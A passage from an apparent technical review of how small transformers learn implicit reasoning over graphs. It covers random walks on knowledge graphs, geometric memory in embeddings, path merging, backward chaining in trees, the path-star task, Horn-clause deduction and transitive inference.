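They tested this idea on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Iran, located in, Asia). In their theory a rule is a sequence of relations, such as "neighbor of, then located in". Imagine a walker that starts at entity e₀ and moves at each step to a random entity one arrow away. The probability that it reaches eₙ by following rule h is

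P(eₙ | e₀, h) = Σ ∏ᵢ 1/|C(eᵢ₋₁)|,

where |C(e)| is the number of entities one arrow from e. The product covers the steps of one path, and the sum covers every path from e₀ to eₙ that follows the rule.

Some rules are better guides than others, so each rule has a weight w for the relation r in the question. The score of a candidate answer e₂ is

S(e₂ | e₁, r) = Σₕ wᵣ(h) P(e₂ | e₁, h).

Wang and colleagues turn scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a constant T = 0.01, taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all entities.

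Suppose a small graph says that Turkey is in Western Asia and lists three of its neighbors, but doesn't include the fact that Turkey is in Asia. Turkey has four outgoing arrows, and every other entity on the paths from Turkey has one, so a random walk from Turkey takes each path with probability 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.

| Path from Turkey | Rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Western Asia, Asia | located in, located in | 1/4 |
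| Iran, Asia | neighbor of, located in | 1/4 |
| Greece, Europe | neighbor of, located in | 1/4 |
| Bulgaria, Europe | neighbor of, located in | 1/4 |

Two paths lead to Asia and two to Europe, so an unweighted sum gives each 1/2. Suppose instead that the first rule has a weight of 1 and the neighbor rule has a weight of only 0.2, because countries often border other continents. Asia then scores 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and Europe scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. With T = 0.01, that gap makes Asia e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as Europe.

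### How closely a trained model matches the sum

Wang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on walks through five knowledge graphs. Every entity and relation was a new token, so the models could not use the meanings of names. The researchers tested the models on questions about facts missing from the graphs.

They compared the models' full output distributions with the sums on the two smallest graphs, Countries (227 entities and two relations) and UMLS, a medical graph (135 entities and 49 relations). The maximum lengths of the training walks and the rules each ranged from 1 to 10. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

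The models' distributions were generally closer to the weighted sum than to the unweighted one. Wang and colleagues estimated the weights from the graph, so the closer match did not come from fitting them to the models. On Countries, the models' accuracy approached that of the weighted sum as the walks grew longer. On UMLS, the models were more accurate than either sum.

Answers in the Countries test lie three hops from the starting entity, yet models trained on walks of fewer than three hops still got a fair number right. No single walk could have shown them the whole path, so they must have used facts from separate walks. Across the five graphs, accuracy rose sharply when the maximum walk length increased from 1 to 5, but on most of them it fell slightly beyond some optimal length, perhaps because long walks put unrelated facts side by side.

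These results support the claim that the models give different rules different importance. They are much weaker evidence that the models compute a sum over paths, because the comparison included no rival mechanism, such as reading the answer from an internal map. It included only the weighted sum, the unweighted sum, a uniform guess and the correct answers. Where a model beats the weighted sum, it must be doing something the sum leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' weights also depend on the starting entity.

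They also prove a bound that connects the outputs to the rules:

KL(answers) ≤ KL(rule weights).

If a model weights the rules as the theory does, its answers will be close to the theory's, but close answers don't show that the weights match. Suppose all of Turkey's listed neighbors were in Asia. A model that used only the neighbor rule and a model that used only "located in, located in" would then give identical answers, even though they put all their weight on different rules. The proof also assumes that a model's output is a mixture over rules, which is part of what the experiment would have to establish. Wang and colleagues claim only that their account is "one (of many) valid ways" to explain how models may come to reason.

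A model's outputs can be misleading about its internal structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, including one trained on random walks. That model made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map reconstructed from its outputs bore little resemblance to the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the same model's internals and reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. The faults in its outputs may therefore come from how the model locates itself on the map or chooses a direction. Here the outputs suggested too little internal structure, but the opposite error is also possible, since a model's outputs could closely match a sum over paths even if the model doesn't compute one.

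### Walks spliced from worked solutions

Wang and colleagues also tried random walks as extra training for math word problems. They used a pretrained model to convert each step of a worked solution, together with everything before it, into a list of numbers. They then grouped similar steps into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a vertex. To generate a walk, they copied a few consecutive steps from one solution, jumped to a step from the same cluster, often in another solution, and continued from there.

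Four open models were trained on these walks for 500 steps and then on the original solutions for 2,000. For comparison, the same models were trained on the original solutions for all 2,500 steps. The table shows their percentage accuracy on three sets of word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | AQUA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.8 → 26.1 | 31.4 → 33.9 | 56.4 → 60.3 |
| Yi 6B | 32.2 → 33.1 | 37.0 → 39.8 | 65.8 → 67.0 |
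| Llama 2 7B | 26.8 → 28.5 | 30.0 → 34.6 | 53.3 → 55.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.1 → 41.2 | 35.0 → 37.4 | 66.4 → 69.0 |

All four models also improved on a set of multi-hop questions and a set of logical deduction problems. However, the gains depend on the settings. For Llama 2 7B, the average over the three math sets rose from 36.7% to 39.6% with 100 clusters, but only to about 37% with 10 or 50, and not at all with 200. With 1,000 steps on the walks instead of 500, it fell to 36.3%. The published scores use the best of these settings, so they may overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. The spliced walks could also help simply because they add variety to a small training set.

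### Learning the graph one fact at a time

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, a follow-up with the same lead author, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on single triples rather than paths, with random numbers in place of names. The models could still often pick out missing facts that follow from the graph's rules. If models reason by combining paths they saw in training, they should have struggled to do this.

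This result seems to conflict with the poor results for walks of length 1 in the earlier study, but the later test was easier. The models chose among ten options instead of all the entities in the graph, and the nine wrong options were picked at random. A model could eliminate many of them just by learning what kind of entity a relation takes. For example, if the relation is "located in", it could reject every option that isn't a place. The score therefore reflects both deduction and knowledge of entity types. Even so, the result makes it less likely that models need to see whole paths in training.

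The follow-up also uses a random walk in a third way, to measure how complex a graph is. Its "graph search entropy" is

H(G) = N (log λ + Hʳ),

where N is the number of entities, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of links, and Hʳ is the average uncertainty about which relation comes next. The term log λ is the most uncertainty per step that a random walk on the graph can have. If every entity has eight outgoing arrows, λ = 8 and each step carries three bits.

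Wang, Tan and colleagues found that the size of the smallest model to reach the best performance grows by roughly 124 parameters per bit of this entropy. Adding ten thousand entities with eight arrows each would therefore require about 3.7 million more parameters, before counting the uncertainty about relations. Despite its name, the measure doesn't imply that the model searches. The proof behind the scaling law assumes that the model stores a short list of coefficients for each entity and retrieves them when the entity appears, which is closer to the representation account.

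### A map that forms in the weights

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give more direct evidence that such training can leave a layout of the whole graph. They contrast two ways to memorize links between vertices. Both start from a vertex's embedding Φ, the list of numbers that the model learns for its token. In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and a separate matrix W records the links. The score for v as the successor of u is

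Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

which is high only if the training data linked u and v directly. In a geometric memory the score is, in the simplest case,

Φ(u) · Φ(v),

so the positions of the embeddings hold the links. Vertices a few hops apart can then lie close together even though they never appeared together in training.

The test used star graphs, in which arms meet at a root. Given the vertex at the tip of one arm, the model had to write the path from the root to that vertex. The first step is the hard part because the root is the graph's only fork. With an associative memory, the model would have to trace the arm backward through as many as ten lookups before it wrote anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that training should almost never find such a procedure without help on the intermediate steps.

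The models were trained on every link in the star graph and on the correct first step for 75% of its arms. On the remaining arms, their accuracy at choosing the first step reached 100% in some cases, on graphs with as many as 50,000 vertices. If each arm of such a graph had ten vertices, a random guess would be right about once in 5,000 tries. The same kind of training fails even on tiny star graphs when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights.

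The embeddings explain the success. The embeddings of an arm's first vertex and tip lay closer to each other than to those of other arms, so the model could choose an arm by picking the first vertex nearest the tip. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at arbitrary values, models could still memorize links but failed at the path task. This is fairly good evidence that the layout helps models find the path, although freezing the embeddings also limits what a model can learn in other ways.

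The layout also formed in models trained only on individual links, so it didn't require practice at finding paths. Further training on first steps alone then gave high accuracy on new arms. This geometric memory was harder to learn than an associative one, taking about 100 training steps on tiny graphs instead of two. It is also no more compact for graphs like these, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why models prefer it.

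In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to memorize random pairings of subjects with attributes. They then replaced the subjects' embeddings with ones constructed for new pairings and left the rest of the network frozen. The model retrieved the new facts without further training, so the embeddings held the facts and the rest of the network had learned a general way to select from them. The experiment covers only one-hop facts, but it supports the idea that embeddings can store relations and not just label them.

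### Why a map can look like a sum over paths

The two theories turn out to be closer than they look. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two vertices of an undirected graph share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The entry for u and v in the ℓ-th power of A counts the walks of ℓ steps between them. In terms of the eigenvectors φₖ of A and their eigenvalues λₖ, that count is

(Aˡ)ᵤᵥ = Σₖ λₖˡ φₖ(u) φₖ(v).

As the walk length ℓ grows, the largest eigenvalues dominate. An eigenvalue of 2 counts twice as much as an eigenvalue of 1 when ℓ = 1, and 1,024 times as much when ℓ = 10. A few coordinates per vertex are therefore enough to estimate the number of long walks between any two vertices without tracing them. In the small models that Noroozizadeh and colleagues analyzed most closely, the embeddings aligned with the eigenvectors that carry this large-scale information.

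A model with such a map could therefore produce much the same answers as a sum over random walks. The correspondence is not exact for Wang and colleagues' graphs, whose arrows have directions and labels, but it is a concrete reason not to infer from similar answers that a model computes such a sum.

The evidence for a map of *logical* structure does not show that the map captures direction. A dot product has the same value in either order, whereas "every zumpus is a yumpus" does not mean that every yumpus is a zumpus. On the large star graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train the models on each link in both directions. The models' map shows which vertices are near each other, which is enough to choose an arm of a star but would not be enough to tell a valid deduction from its converse. The experiments also cover only a few shapes of graph and small to mid-sized models trained from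 scratch, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to natural language.

*ALPINE* (2024) analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer and concludes that it learns direct links and the connections shown within individual training paths, but not those that require combining paths. If one training path runs from zumpus to yumpus and another from yumpus to tumpus, such a model doesn't work out that zumpus leads to tumpus. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that one earlier failure of this kind happened because the model trained only on paths and never on individual links. They also used deeper models, so the disagreement may be due to the training data, the architecture or both.

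### Steering by distance to the goal

In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied directed graphs, and their model comes closest to the mixed account. They trained small transformers on sequences containing a goal node, a start node and then a randomly chosen path between them. At test time, the models had to connect pairs of nodes they had not seen together.

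In a one-layer version, attention fell mainly on the goal and the current vertex. Khona and colleagues built a simplified algorithm from the model's own numbers. It adds the value vectors of the goal and the current vertex, the vectors that attention would pass on, and moves to the vertex x whose embedding has the largest dot product with the total:

score(x) = Φ(x) · (v_goal + v_current).

On 500 new pairs, the algorithm succeeded 99.8% of the time and the trained model 99.6%. On a larger set, the algorithm and the model produced identical paths more than 75% of the time. This is better evidence of mechanism than the match with Wang and colleagues' sum, because the algorithm uses parts of the trained model instead of quantities computed from the graph. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had changed those parts inside the model and observed the predicted wrong turns.

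Vertices closer to the goal tended to have a larger dot product with the goal's vector. If Rex's categories were stored in the weights, yumpus would score higher than dumpus when the goal was tumpus, and the model would take the correct branch without exploring either. The current vertex's vector presumably raises the scores of the vertices that the current vertex links to. Because the algorithm uses different vectors for the goal and for the next step, closeness can depend on direction, as deduction requires.

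A model like this still chooses one step at a time, but it uses an internal map of the graph instead of choosing at random. It was trained on randomly chosen paths but tended to write shorter ones, because it gave higher scores to vertices near the goal. It first stopped writing links that don't exist, then began to get much better at reaching the goal from about the 200th training step. It apparently learned the individual links before it learned which of them were useful.

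Khona and colleagues trained other models to output whether a path exists without first writing it out. These did worse than models that wrote the path, especially when the nodes in the test were farther apart than those in training. This may be because the stored distances are accurate enough to rank the next steps but too rough to determine in one forward pass whether a path connects distant nodes.

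### Tracing remembered links through the layers

Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, investigated where a model stores individual links. They trained a five-layer variant of GPT-2 to find paths, then gave it a single vertex and checked which vertices it predicted next. To trace each prediction, they trained transcoders, which are simpler stand-ins for the model's layers that break each layer's computation into parts researchers can follow.

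The predicted vertices were mostly true neighbors, but the links to them were spread across different parts of the model. In one example, the embedding and first layers were enough to recall one neighbor, while another needed contributions from every layer. Models with 96 numbers per token spread their links fairly evenly across the layers. In models with 192, the embeddings alone could supply all of a vertex's neighbors. These are one-hop links, so they don't favor either random search or internal logical structure. However, editing a link in one layer may leave it partly intact elsewhere.

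Dai and colleagues' training prompts also contained part of the graph, but their models didn't always stay within that part. On a 10-vertex graph, the models learned to find paths through the complete graph before they learned to use only the links in the prompt. On a 50-vertex graph, they sometimes wrote paths that were valid in the complete graph but used links missing from the prompt. A model can therefore answer a question about its prompt partly from its weights.

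## How small trained models search a graph given in the prompt

When every prompt contains a new graph, a model can't memorize the graph in its weights, so it has to learn a procedure that works on any graph and apply it as it processes the prompt. Researchers have trained small transformers to do this and analyzed their internal computations. In the two cases they understand in most detail, the models follow many links at once within a forward pass and store the results in their activations.

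### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in binary trees, in which each node has at most two children. Each prompt listed the 15 links of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal node at the end of a branch and then the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

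Its main method is backward chaining, which starts at the goal and climbs toward the root. Rex's categories form a small tree, with zumpus as the root and tumpus as the goal, so the method would work on them like this:

1. In layer 1, the model copies the start of each link into the token for its end. The token for tumpus now records that its parent is yumpus. The model also copies the goal, tumpus, into the last token of the prompt, where it will produce its answer.
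2. In layer 2, attention at the last token finds the link that ends at tumpus and copies its start, yumpus.
3. In layer 3, attention finds the link that ends at yumpus and copies zumpus. This is the current position, so the next step on the path is yumpus.

Because each node in a tree has only one parent, the model never has to compare yumpus with dumpus.

Probes support the first step. After layer 1, a linear probe could read the whole link from the token for its end with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum, compared with 0.11 before that layer. For the later steps, Brinkmann and colleagues used a test called causal scrubbing. If the account is right, attention in layer ℓ passes on the node ℓ − 1 links above the goal and nothing else that matters. The researchers therefore took pairs of trees that shared this node and replaced the attention output from one tree with the output from the other.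 They measured the effect as

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L is the prediction loss after the swap, for uniform guessing and for the intact model. A value of 1 means that the swap did no harm, and 0 means that it left the model no better than guessing. The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five links, which is as far as a six-layer model can climb if it uses its first layer to record the links.

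For longer paths, the model climbs from several vertices at once. It stores partial paths in register tokens, which are tokens such as commas whose own content it doesn't need. On an eight-link chain from vertex 0 to vertex 8, for example, the last token could climb from 8 to 5 in layers 2 to 4 while a register token climbs from 5 to 2. The last token could then copy the register token's partial path and jump from 5 straight to 2.

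A probe recovered these partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 93%. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' activations with those from another tree, the model's predictions didn't change on paths of up to four links, barely changed at five and got much worse beyond that, so the model uses the stored partial paths to solve longer ones.

The model also has a fallback for when climbing and merging aren't enough. For every link that doesn't start at the current node, the last two layers raise the score of the node at the link's start and lower the score of the node at its end. These changes roughly cancel for most nodes inside the tree. But the link to a child of the current node starts at the current node, so the child's score isn't lowered, and it rises if the child has children of its own. The model therefore favors children that aren't leaves. This rule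 ignores the goal, but it makes sense on a long path, because a node can't be a leaf if the goal is still several links beyond it.

Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that listed the links from the leaves up to the root, although the model had trained on shuffled lists. They report that the model seems to use similar mechanisms for other orders, with minor variations.

### Reachable sets that double

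In most logic problems, several rules can lead to the same conclusion, so a backward search can also branch. Saparov and colleagues trained their models on directed graphs that allow such branching. Their main models had six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden size of 16. They trained on 883 million generated examples with up to 41 vertices each.

These models use path merging. For each vertex, the model stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer expands that set by adding the set of a vertex at its edge. In the chain 0 → 1 → 2 → … → 8, if each vertex's set starts with only itself and the next vertex, the set for vertex 0 can extend to vertex 2 after one layer, vertex 4 after two and vertex 8 after three.

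| Stage | Set at 0 | Set at 1 | Set at 2 | Set at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After one merge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| After two merges | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 5–8 |
| After three merges | 1–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

In the first merge, vertex 0 copies the set at vertex 1. In the second, it copies the set at vertex 2, which by then reaches vertex 4. In the third, it copies the set at vertex 4, which reaches vertex 8. If Rₖ(v) is the set at v after k merges and u is the vertex in that set farthest from v, each merge on this chain computes

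Rₖ₊₁(v) = Rₖ(v) ∪ Rₖ(u).

Three merges cover eight links, which would take eight layers at one link per layer, and k merges cover 2ᵏ links. The model can also use the sets to choose a branch at a fork. If vertex 0 also linked to a dead end at vertex 9, the goal would be in the set at vertex 1 but not in the set at vertex 9. A model can also run the procedure in reverse and store the vertices from which each vertex is reachable.

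### How the researchers recovered the algorithm

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each example. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, then to a high value, and marked it as important if the change substantially lowered the score of the model's original answer. They then worked back through the earlier layers, looking for weights that affected either the answer or the operations they had already marked.

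To find out why one token attended to another, the researchers replaced one vertex's label with an unused label, or removed the information about one token's position, and checked whether the match between the two tokens weakened. If it did, the activations of one of those tokens must have contained information about the altered vertex or position. They could then trace that information from layer to layer.

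Saparov and colleagues counted an example as explained only if an unbroken series of merges, from the first layer to the final answer, carried information about every vertex on the path. They tested 2,000 examples, 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 20. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained model. This is strong evidence that the trained models learned the algorithm. It doesn't rule out that they also use other methods, because the analysis discarded attention operations that didn't fit path merging. The researchers acknowledge that some examples may also involve heuristics.

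These small models search many branches in parallel and store the results as reachable sets. The sets include relations not stated in any premise, which is one of the main requirements for an internal representation of logical structure. The models therefore build this representation by searching. The results don't fit a random walk, in which a model would follow one branch and ignore the goal. They also don't fit a map stored in advance, because the weights contain a procedure and the graph comes from the prompt.

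### What the models learned and failed to learn

How well the same architecture learned to search depended on the graphs it was trained on. When Saparov and colleagues placed links at random, most graphs had a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and larger lookaheads were exponentially rarer. A model trained on these graphs was inaccurate even at a lookahead of 5, which it had seen in training. A model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on some other graphs but less well on the random ones. A third model, trained on a "balanced" set with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20 and no useful shortcuts, was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. A model trained on ordinary text could therefore search poorly because that text rarely requires much lookahead.

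Even balanced training didn't produce a fully general method. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger. Four full merges are enough for 16 links, so the model would have gone further if every merge had doubled its reach. Saparov and colleagues found that the models often merged smaller sets than they could have. In the chain above, suppose that vertex 0 copied the set at vertex 1 in the second merge instead of the set at vertex 2. Its set would then include vertices 1 to 3, and the third merge would reach vertex 7 but miss the goal at 8. Training doesn't push a model to merge efficiently if the examples never require the full reach of its layers.

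Larger graphs were also harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with a fixed hidden size from 14 random starting points at each maximum graph size, and fewer runs succeeded as that maximum rose. They then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and varied the number of parameters. Larger models improved faster at first, but model size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to solve the task.

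Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models to continue a depth-first search, given the vertices visited so far. Writing out the steps this way reduced the number of layers a model needed. The models could learn the task at every graph size tested, but larger graphs still took more training. Bigger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so they had no overall advantage.

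### The path-star problem

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced the path-star task in 2024. The prompt gives the model a star graph with D arms, and the model must write out the arm that leads to the goal. Models trained in the usual way choose the right arm only about 1/D of the time, no better than random guessing.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains the failure with an arm that runs from 29 through 12, 6 and 59 to 2. To predict 12, the model must work back from the goal, 2, through 59 and 6. But in standard training, the model is given the correct earlier vertices when it predicts each new one. Once it has 12, it can find 6 by looking up a single link, and then find 59 the same way. The model learns this easy lookup, which leaves only one token per example to teach it how to find the right arm.

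Frydenlund trained eight-layer models on 100 million examples each, and they failed even on graphs with two arms and nine vertices. He then changed the training in several ways:

- **Hiding earlier vertices.** If the model can't see 12 when it predicts 6, it has to work back from 2 through 59. This teaches it part of the procedure it needs to choose 12.
- **Predicting more than the next vertex.** At the first choice, the model learns to rank 12 above 6, 6 above 59 and 59 above 2, with all of them above the vertices on other arms. The easy lookup is no longer enough.
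- **Listing each arm's links in order.** The links of different arms are still mixed together, but each link comes after the one that leads to it. Models could learn this version with ordinary training, so part of the difficulty comes from the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones.

These changes made the task learnable, but the models still struggled when the graph had longer arms or more of them. Other researchers had already had some success by using new architectures or hiding all the earlier vertices during training. Frydenlund's changes show that neither is necessary, at least on small graphs. A score of 1/D is weak evidence that transformers can't search, because the same kind of model can learn the task when its training rewards the intermediate steps.

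Saparov and colleagues succeeded on star graphs partly because they trained their models to predict only the next vertex, so the models couldn't get most of their training predictions right through easy lookups. They also let tokens attend in both directions and mixed arms of different lengths, which gave the models easier cases to learn from.

Brinkmann and colleagues' trees may have been learnable for a similar reason. A fork just above the goal requires a shorter climb than one near the root, so a single path can contain both easy and hard versions of the same problem. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, revised 2026) studied the same tree task in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* and concluded that training on written paths acts as a curriculum, helping the model learn more complex patterns gradually. Without such training, their models learned the task only when the data contained biases they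 could exploit.

### What training can find, in theory

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn by gradient descent to find paths in trees if it writes out enough steps. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors.

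In the simpler version of their task, the model writes the path from the goal back to the root. Its attention gives a link the score α if the link ends at the current node and 0 if it doesn't. In a tree with 15 links, the first step involves 17 items, including the two that mark the goal and the root, so the correct link gets a share

e^α / (e^α + 16)

of the attention. That is 90% for α = 5 and 99.9% for α = 10. Training increases α, so the model's choice of parent becomes more and more reliable.

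To write the path from the root to the goal, Yang and colleagues' model first writes it backward, climbing from the goal to the root, and then reverses it. This takes two attention heads, one to find the next node and one to track whether the model is still climbing or has reached the root and should turn around. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer model does the climbing internally, while Yang and colleagues' model needs fewer layers because it writes out each step. Their proof covers new trees as well as those in training, but it assumes that the embeddings are linearly independent, so each embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are node labels.

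Trees have no dead ends when a model works backward. Ma and Sojoudi study general directed graphs, where a written search may have to turn back. In their two-layer model, one attention head gives a high score c₁ to each child of the current vertex and cancels the score if the text already contains that child. Another head gives a lower score c₂ to the vertex from which the search arrived. The model therefore moves forward whenever it can and backtracks only when it can't. If it happens to try the dumpus branch first in Rex's problem, the search goes like this:

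| Current vertex | Unvisited children, score c₁ | Way back, score c₂ | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| zumpus | yumpus, dumpus | none | dumpus |
| dumpus | rompus | zumpus | rompus |
| rompus | none | dumpus | dumpus |
| dumpus | none | zumpus | zumpus |
| zumpus | yumpus | none | yumpus |
| yumpus | tumpus | zumpus | tumpus |

This search is systematic, although the model may choose arbitrarily between two unvisited children. The written text records which nodes the model has visited, and the attention heads use that record to rule out branches.

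Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a one-layer model needs much more capacity to do this on a graph with many links. They measure capacity as the number of attention heads times the width of the embeddings times the precision of each number. For N vertices, one layer can need capacity proportional to N², compared with N log N for their two-layer model. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result, because the one-layer bound depends on the number of links, and a tree with N vertices has only N − 1.

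To prove that training finds the search procedure, they fix the first layer and part of the second by hand, then train the rest on a single graph shape with its vertices relabeled. In their simulations, such a model eventually made valid moves at all 64,325 test points from 300 random graphs. The result shows that training can complete a nearly finished search mechanism, but not that a model would build one from scratch.

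### Rules with several conditions

Path-finding covers only rules with one condition. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) studied Horn clauses, which are rules where one or more conditions lead to a single conclusion, such as "if a and b, then c". The model had to decide whether a query followed from the given facts and rules.

Doubling is much harder when rules have several conditions. A model can join "a leads to b" and "b leads to c" into "a leads to c", which is no more complicated than the original rules. But suppose that c requires both a and b, and each of those requires two further facts. The joined rule for c then has four conditions. Going one level deeper can give it eight, and k levels can give it 2ᵏ. In the first version of their paper, Vompa and Tammet argued that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm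 of depth for single-condition chains, but in proportion to depth, in the worst case, for rules with several conditions. The second estimate assumes that each layer can perform only one retrieval step in a sequence.

The researchers trained models on problems with up to 30 propositions and a depth of up to 6, and took several steps to remove shortcuts. In the original data, for example, the number of times the query appeared had a 0.43 correlation with the answer. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers reduced the correlation to 0.08. The researchers also let the tokens in the problem attend to one another in both directions.

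The most helpful change was to train each model both to answer directly and to write out a derivation. The model produced each output from the problem alone, so it couldn't copy the direct answer from the derivation. In eight-layer models, this raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 19 percentage points on problems from a different generator, within the same limits on size and depth. Learning to write the steps apparently helped the models carry them out internally.

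With these changes, Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. Direct answers became about as accurate as answers with a chain of thought on problems up to depth 6, but writing out the steps still worked better on problems deeper than those in training. The deep models had learned to deduce internally over a limited range, but had not learned a procedure they could extend indefinitely.

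To investigate how the models did it, Vompa and Tammet used a probe to test whether the activations at each token in the problem indicated that a proposition was provable. The signal became clearer as they added layers, even for intermediate conclusions that the query didn't mention. This is what we would expect if the model worked forward from the facts and stored each new conclusion where its proposition appeared in the prompt. However, they didn't test whether changing these activations changed the answers, and they caution that a model may learn more than one algorithm.

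Vompa and Tammet's result may be consistent with Saparov and colleagues' finding that larger models did no better. Vompa and Tammet added layers and taught the models the intermediate steps, while Saparov and colleagues mainly made their models wider. Extra layers let a model carry out a longer sequence of operations, which extra width alone doesn't.

Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models from scratch to answer questions of two, three and four hops without written steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. With path merging, a model can follow more than one hop per layer, but models don't always learn to do so.

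### How these models differ from deployed ones

The small models trained on one task, often with data designed to make shortcuts useless, whereas deployed language models learn many tasks at once from enormous collections of text. The small models' prompts were also much tidier. Each vertex had a single-token name, whereas a category in ordinary text may take several tokens, and a reader may have to work out that two phrases refer to the same thing. Brinkmann and colleagues even used different tokens for the same vertex depending on whether it started or ended a link. Vompa and Tammet labeled tokens by their logical roles, such as the conclusion of a rule, so their models didn't have to infer those roles.

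The most important difference in architecture is which tokens can attend to each other. In Saparov and colleagues' main models, every token could attend to every other, so the activations at zumpus could include conclusions drawn from rules anywhere in the prompt. In most deployed models, tokens can attend only to earlier ones. If "every zumpus is a yumpus" comes before "every yumpus is a tumpus", the activations at zumpus in the first sentence can't include the conclusion that zumpuses are tumpuses. The model would have to store that conclusion at a later token, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model does with its registers and the last token of the prompt.

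Saparov and colleagues repeated their scaling experiments with models whose tokens could attend only to earlier ones, and with a position encoding common in current language models. These models had the same difficulty with larger graphs. They were still small and trained from scratch on one task, and Maltoni and Ferrara warn that large language models may not use the mechanisms found in such models.

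There is also some evidence that larger models can handle longer deductions. In *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on generated logic problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The training required grew as a power of the problems' difficulty. Doubling the difficulty took about 2 times as much training for the simplest logic (an exponent of 1.04) and 6 times as much for the richest (2.60). Starting with easier problems reduced the training required. These figures measure how quickly the models learned to solve the problems. The models could have improved by searching better in their written reasoning, by building better internal representations, or both.

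## Chains of comparisons and the effect of distance

Solvers that search imperfectly and solvers that represent logical structure imperfectly both do worse on longer proofs, which makes them hard to tell apart. Orderings make it easier. If Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal and Cal is taller than Dee, then Ann is taller than Dee. Psychologists call this kind of conclusion transitive inference and have studied it in children, monkeys, rats and birds. The symbolic distance between two items is the number of premises separating them, which is 1 for Ann and Ben and 3 for Ann and Dee. For a solver that places all four people on an internal scale, Ann and Dee should be the easiest pair to compare, because they are farthest apart. For a solver that steps from Ann to Ben to Cal to Dee, they should be the hardest pair, because comparing them takes the most steps.

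### Two opposite predictions

Russin and colleagues call these the geometric and algebraic strategies. A geometric solver works out every item's rank in advance and answers by comparing two ranks. Suppose the ranks differ by d, and the comparison adds random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The answer is right as long as the noise doesn't outweigh the difference, which has probability

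P(correct) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

An algebraic solver stores no ranks. It starts at one of the two items, walks along the premises in a random direction, and stops when it reaches the other item or the end of the line. Reaching the end also settles the question, because the other item must then be on the opposite side. If the walk takes L steps and the solver has a budget of K steps, it guesses whenever the budget runs out, so

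P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K).

Russin and colleagues illustrate the formulas with σ = 3 and a budget that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps. In a line of nine people, with no questions about the two at the ends, consider two people at distance 4. A walk toward the target takes 4 steps, which fits the budget 40% of the time. A walk the other way reaches the end in 1, 2 or 3 steps, which fits 80% of the time on average. The solver therefore finishes 60% of its walks and answers 80% of these questions correctly.

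| Symbolic distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric strategy | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Algebraic strategy | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

Neighboring items need no walk because a premise states how they compare. For pairs farther apart, the algebraic decline is gentle because the items lie close to the ends of the chain, so a walk in the wrong direction is short.

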